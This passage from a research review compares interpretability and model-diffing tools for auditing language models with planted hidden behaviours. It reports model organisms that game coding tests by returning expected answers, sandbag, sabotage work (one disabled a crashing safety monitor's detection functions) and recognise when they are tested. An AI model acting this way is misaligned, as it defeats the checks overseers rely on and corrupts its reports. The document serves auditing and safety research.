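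SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles (language models that answer questions about activations) and one form of steering did better. On the easiest models, the five tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The same tools lowered it by about four percentage points on the models trained with penalties for confessing.

The advantage of text completion also depends on how the models learned their behaviour. It revealed the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, but its average on the two groups trained on chats must be about 31%, since all four groups are the same size. A model trained on documents about itself will often produce similar documents when it continues raw text, so the tool partly makes up for not having the training data. It may help much less if the model learned its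 behaviour another way.

The SAE test was narrower than the comparisons of two models by OpenAI and others. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model on 50 fixed, generic prompts and used an SAE trained for the original Llama at layer 50. They listed the 50 most active latents at each token, then used Claude to remove uninformative ones. By contrast, OpenAI's search for persona latents looked for those that had become more active through fine-tuning.

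Fixed prompts also limit what an SAE can reveal. No activation-based tool helped the agent discover that the model favoured Anthropic researchers. User sampling helped because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

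### Why good evidence may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having another model judge whether the tools' outputs contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent, partly because it often didn't use them. The agent never tried text completion without generated prompts in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

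Tools also distracted the agent from things it would have found by itself. With summaries from the automated behavioural auditor, it questioned the target model about a third as often as without them, and spent half of those runs testing ideas from the summaries. It found models' excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but found their concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs instead of 60.

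The agent also had trouble turning relevant evidence into the right hypothesis. One organism cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Someone who knows the behaviour can see why these latents are relevant, but one would also expect them in any model dealing with programming.

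SAE evidence worked better when the topic was unusual. One organism expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the agent with ordinary chat noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, the agent saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. The agent did better with other methods that didn't use the SAE, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either text completion or prefilling with generated prompts.

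A more capable agent might make better use of the same latents. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that as agents improve, they will more often turn good evidence into successful audits. They developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which could have made the tools look slightly better than they are.

The benchmark's one unplanted behaviour was that some models continued past the end of their answers and made up a reply from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this by having a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts, 20.3% of which showed it. Simply reading the outputs was therefore enough to find this unknown side effect. They traced it to an error in the training data for the models that had learned from penalised confessions, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

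### Hidden rules that a model won't explain

A tool may seem to reveal something hidden that the auditor could have learned by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each version receives ten pieces of information and makes a yes-or-no decision using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might depend on whether logging is off and whether oversight is low. Zhong and colleagues trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give no explanation, and some to describe a false rule based on unrelated information.

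The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict its decisions on 90 new inputs. It had no access to the original Gemma model or the training data. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can improve these predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

I is the information, in nats, that the tool provides about the model's decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the example decisions, the model's explanation and the new input. One bit is about 0.69 nats. A tool that provides 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule fully and truthfully, I is close to zero and no tool can raise accuracy much.

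When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any interpretability method. When they didn't, gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each piece of information affects the decision, raised accuracy by three to five points. SAEs and circuit tracing with transcoders gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that much of what these tools show reflects the prompt's content rather than how the model decides. A latent for logging could fire whenever the prompt mentions logging, whether or not the rule uses it. This is a weakness for auditors trying to find exact conditions, but *Pando* is an especially hard test for dictionaries. An SAE may be better at revealing an unexpected topic, as it did with AI regulation, than at identifying which of ten expected topics affects a decision.

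### Comparing what two models write

An auditor who has the original model can compare its answers with the fine-tuned model's without examining the internals of either. This comparison is a fairer baseline for a crosscoder or a diff-SAE than questioning the fine-tuned model alone, because those dictionaries also need both models.

*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* supports this choice of baseline. It compares an agent that writes its own prompts and sends them to both the original and the changed model with a nearly identical agent that can question only the changed model. The changes were subtle, such as answers that were 10% longer or Python code with different indentation. The agent with both models did better in almost every case. Access to the original model therefore helps even without a dictionary, so an experiment that gives only the crosscoder this access would overstate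 what the crosscoder adds.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares two methods for finding differences between models from their answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, groups similar ones and summarises them. In the second, a separate model with an SAE reads the answers, and the researchers look for latents that fire more often on one model's text. The methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the language model described behaviour more directly. For example, when comparing two Gemini models, the language model found that one used more tables, while the SAE method found that it used more of the characters that draw tables.

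The SAE here describes finished text, so it can't detect anything that the audited model represents but doesn't write. This result therefore doesn't show that simple comparisons can replace the dictionaries that auditors apply to a model's own activations.

One model organism was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user was a woman. Both methods missed this assumption and reported real side effects instead, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The researchers later found that the assumption never appeared in the model's answers. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

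The agent that writes its own prompts also failed to find the gender assumption. Its developers argue that fine-tuning the model organism caused other differences that were easier to notice. This is a reasonable defence of the agent, since the differences it reported seemed to be real. But an auditor of a commercial model faces the same problem, because ordinary fine-tuning also causes many changes that have nothing to do with safety.

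*Diff Mining* gets more information from the outputs because it also uses the scores of tokens that a model doesn't choose. For each token v after a given text,

Δ(v) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the original model

The method finds the tokens with the largest increases at each point in a large sample of ordinary text, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. If fine-tuning taught a model about baking, "cake" may gain a little almost everywhere, even if the model never writes it. On models with many planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases without prompts aimed at them.

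A list of tokens can help an auditor decide where to look, but it isn't a description of what the model has learned. *Diff Mining* can also group tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in code, this produced one group about baking, another mostly about code and a third made up of words in capitals, which came from headings in the synthetic training documents. An auditor could easily mistake such traces of the training documents for part of the behaviour.

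*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tries to separate the planted behaviour from such side effects, using two methods that don't need a dictionary. The first subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix of differences, on the assumption that fine-tuning concentrates the behaviour there. The second exaggerates the difference between the two models' token scores while generating text.

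### Searching for sabotage

Auditors may also need to tell which of several models is misbehaving. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of auditors tried to find models that deliberately performed below their ability. *Diff Mining* reports that the team classified only one of five models correctly. SAEs looked promising after the game, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. They caution that the later results aren't strong evidence that SAEs would have changed the outcome.

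A blind auditing game at Anthropic that used no dictionary had a better result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two harmless models for comparison. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a researcher who reviewed the results correctly identified all five models within two hours. One saboteur, asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, had made the monitor's detection functions return nothing.

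The automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs in its report. It had usually described the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

This was an easier problem than Marks and colleagues' game, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The result shows that auditors can catch some dangerous models from behaviour alone, but it provides little evidence about models that behave well whenever they suspect a test.

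### Many layers against one

The benchmarks and output comparisons gave auditors different kinds of access:

| | Original model | Training data | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | No | No | SAE at one layer |
| Zhong and colleagues | No | No | SAEs; transcoders for circuit tracing |
| *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* | Yes | No | SAE in a separate model that reads the answers |
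| *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* | Yes | No | None |
| *Diff Mining* | Yes | No | None |

AuditBench and *Pando* applied dictionaries to the audited model's activations, but the auditor couldn't compare that model with the original. Their poor SAE results are therefore evidence against giving an auditor a list of active latents, but not against ranking latents by how much they changed between the two models or training a dictionary on both. Where the auditor could compare the models, the methods used only outputs, except that the agent with the Activation Difference Lens had access to both models' activations. That method has no dictionary.

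No published test seems to have compared a many-layer dictionary with per-layer SAEs on the same hidden behaviours. *Pando* comes closest. It tested SAEs and circuit tracing, which follows connections between transcoders at different layers, but neither helped reliably, so the result doesn't favour one over the other. *Pando* also used transcoders trained separately for each layer, not a layer crosscoder or a CLT.

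A useful test would give the same agent both models and let it use per-layer SAEs, a many-layer dictionary or only the models' outputs. It would also need model organisms trained in different ways, because *AuditBench* found that the difficulty of auditing varied greatly with the training method. *The Model Organism Lottery* reached a similar conclusion about how easy organisms are to interpret. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe crosscoders as a first step that auditors should follow with other methods.

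### Dictionaries in release audits

Anthropic's system cards contain the clearest examples of developers using dictionaries to audit models before release. The company compared SAE latents across the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using earlier versions of the model that the agents in AuditBench did not have. Some test-related latents had become more active, including one that Hua identifies as an "AI safety" latent.

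These latents also responded to a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Suppressing them made the model mention being tested much less often.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 also appears largely able to distinguish internally between tests and real use, and that it mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did. So far, this awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour. An auditor with labelled examples could look for this distinction using a linear probe instead of a dictionary.

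*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic trained it on a snapshot taken during post-training, so it could learn features the base model lacked. Some of its latents represented strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion and bypassing security. The auditors used gradients to estimate which latents affected the model's behaviour, much as OpenAI did with misaligned answers.
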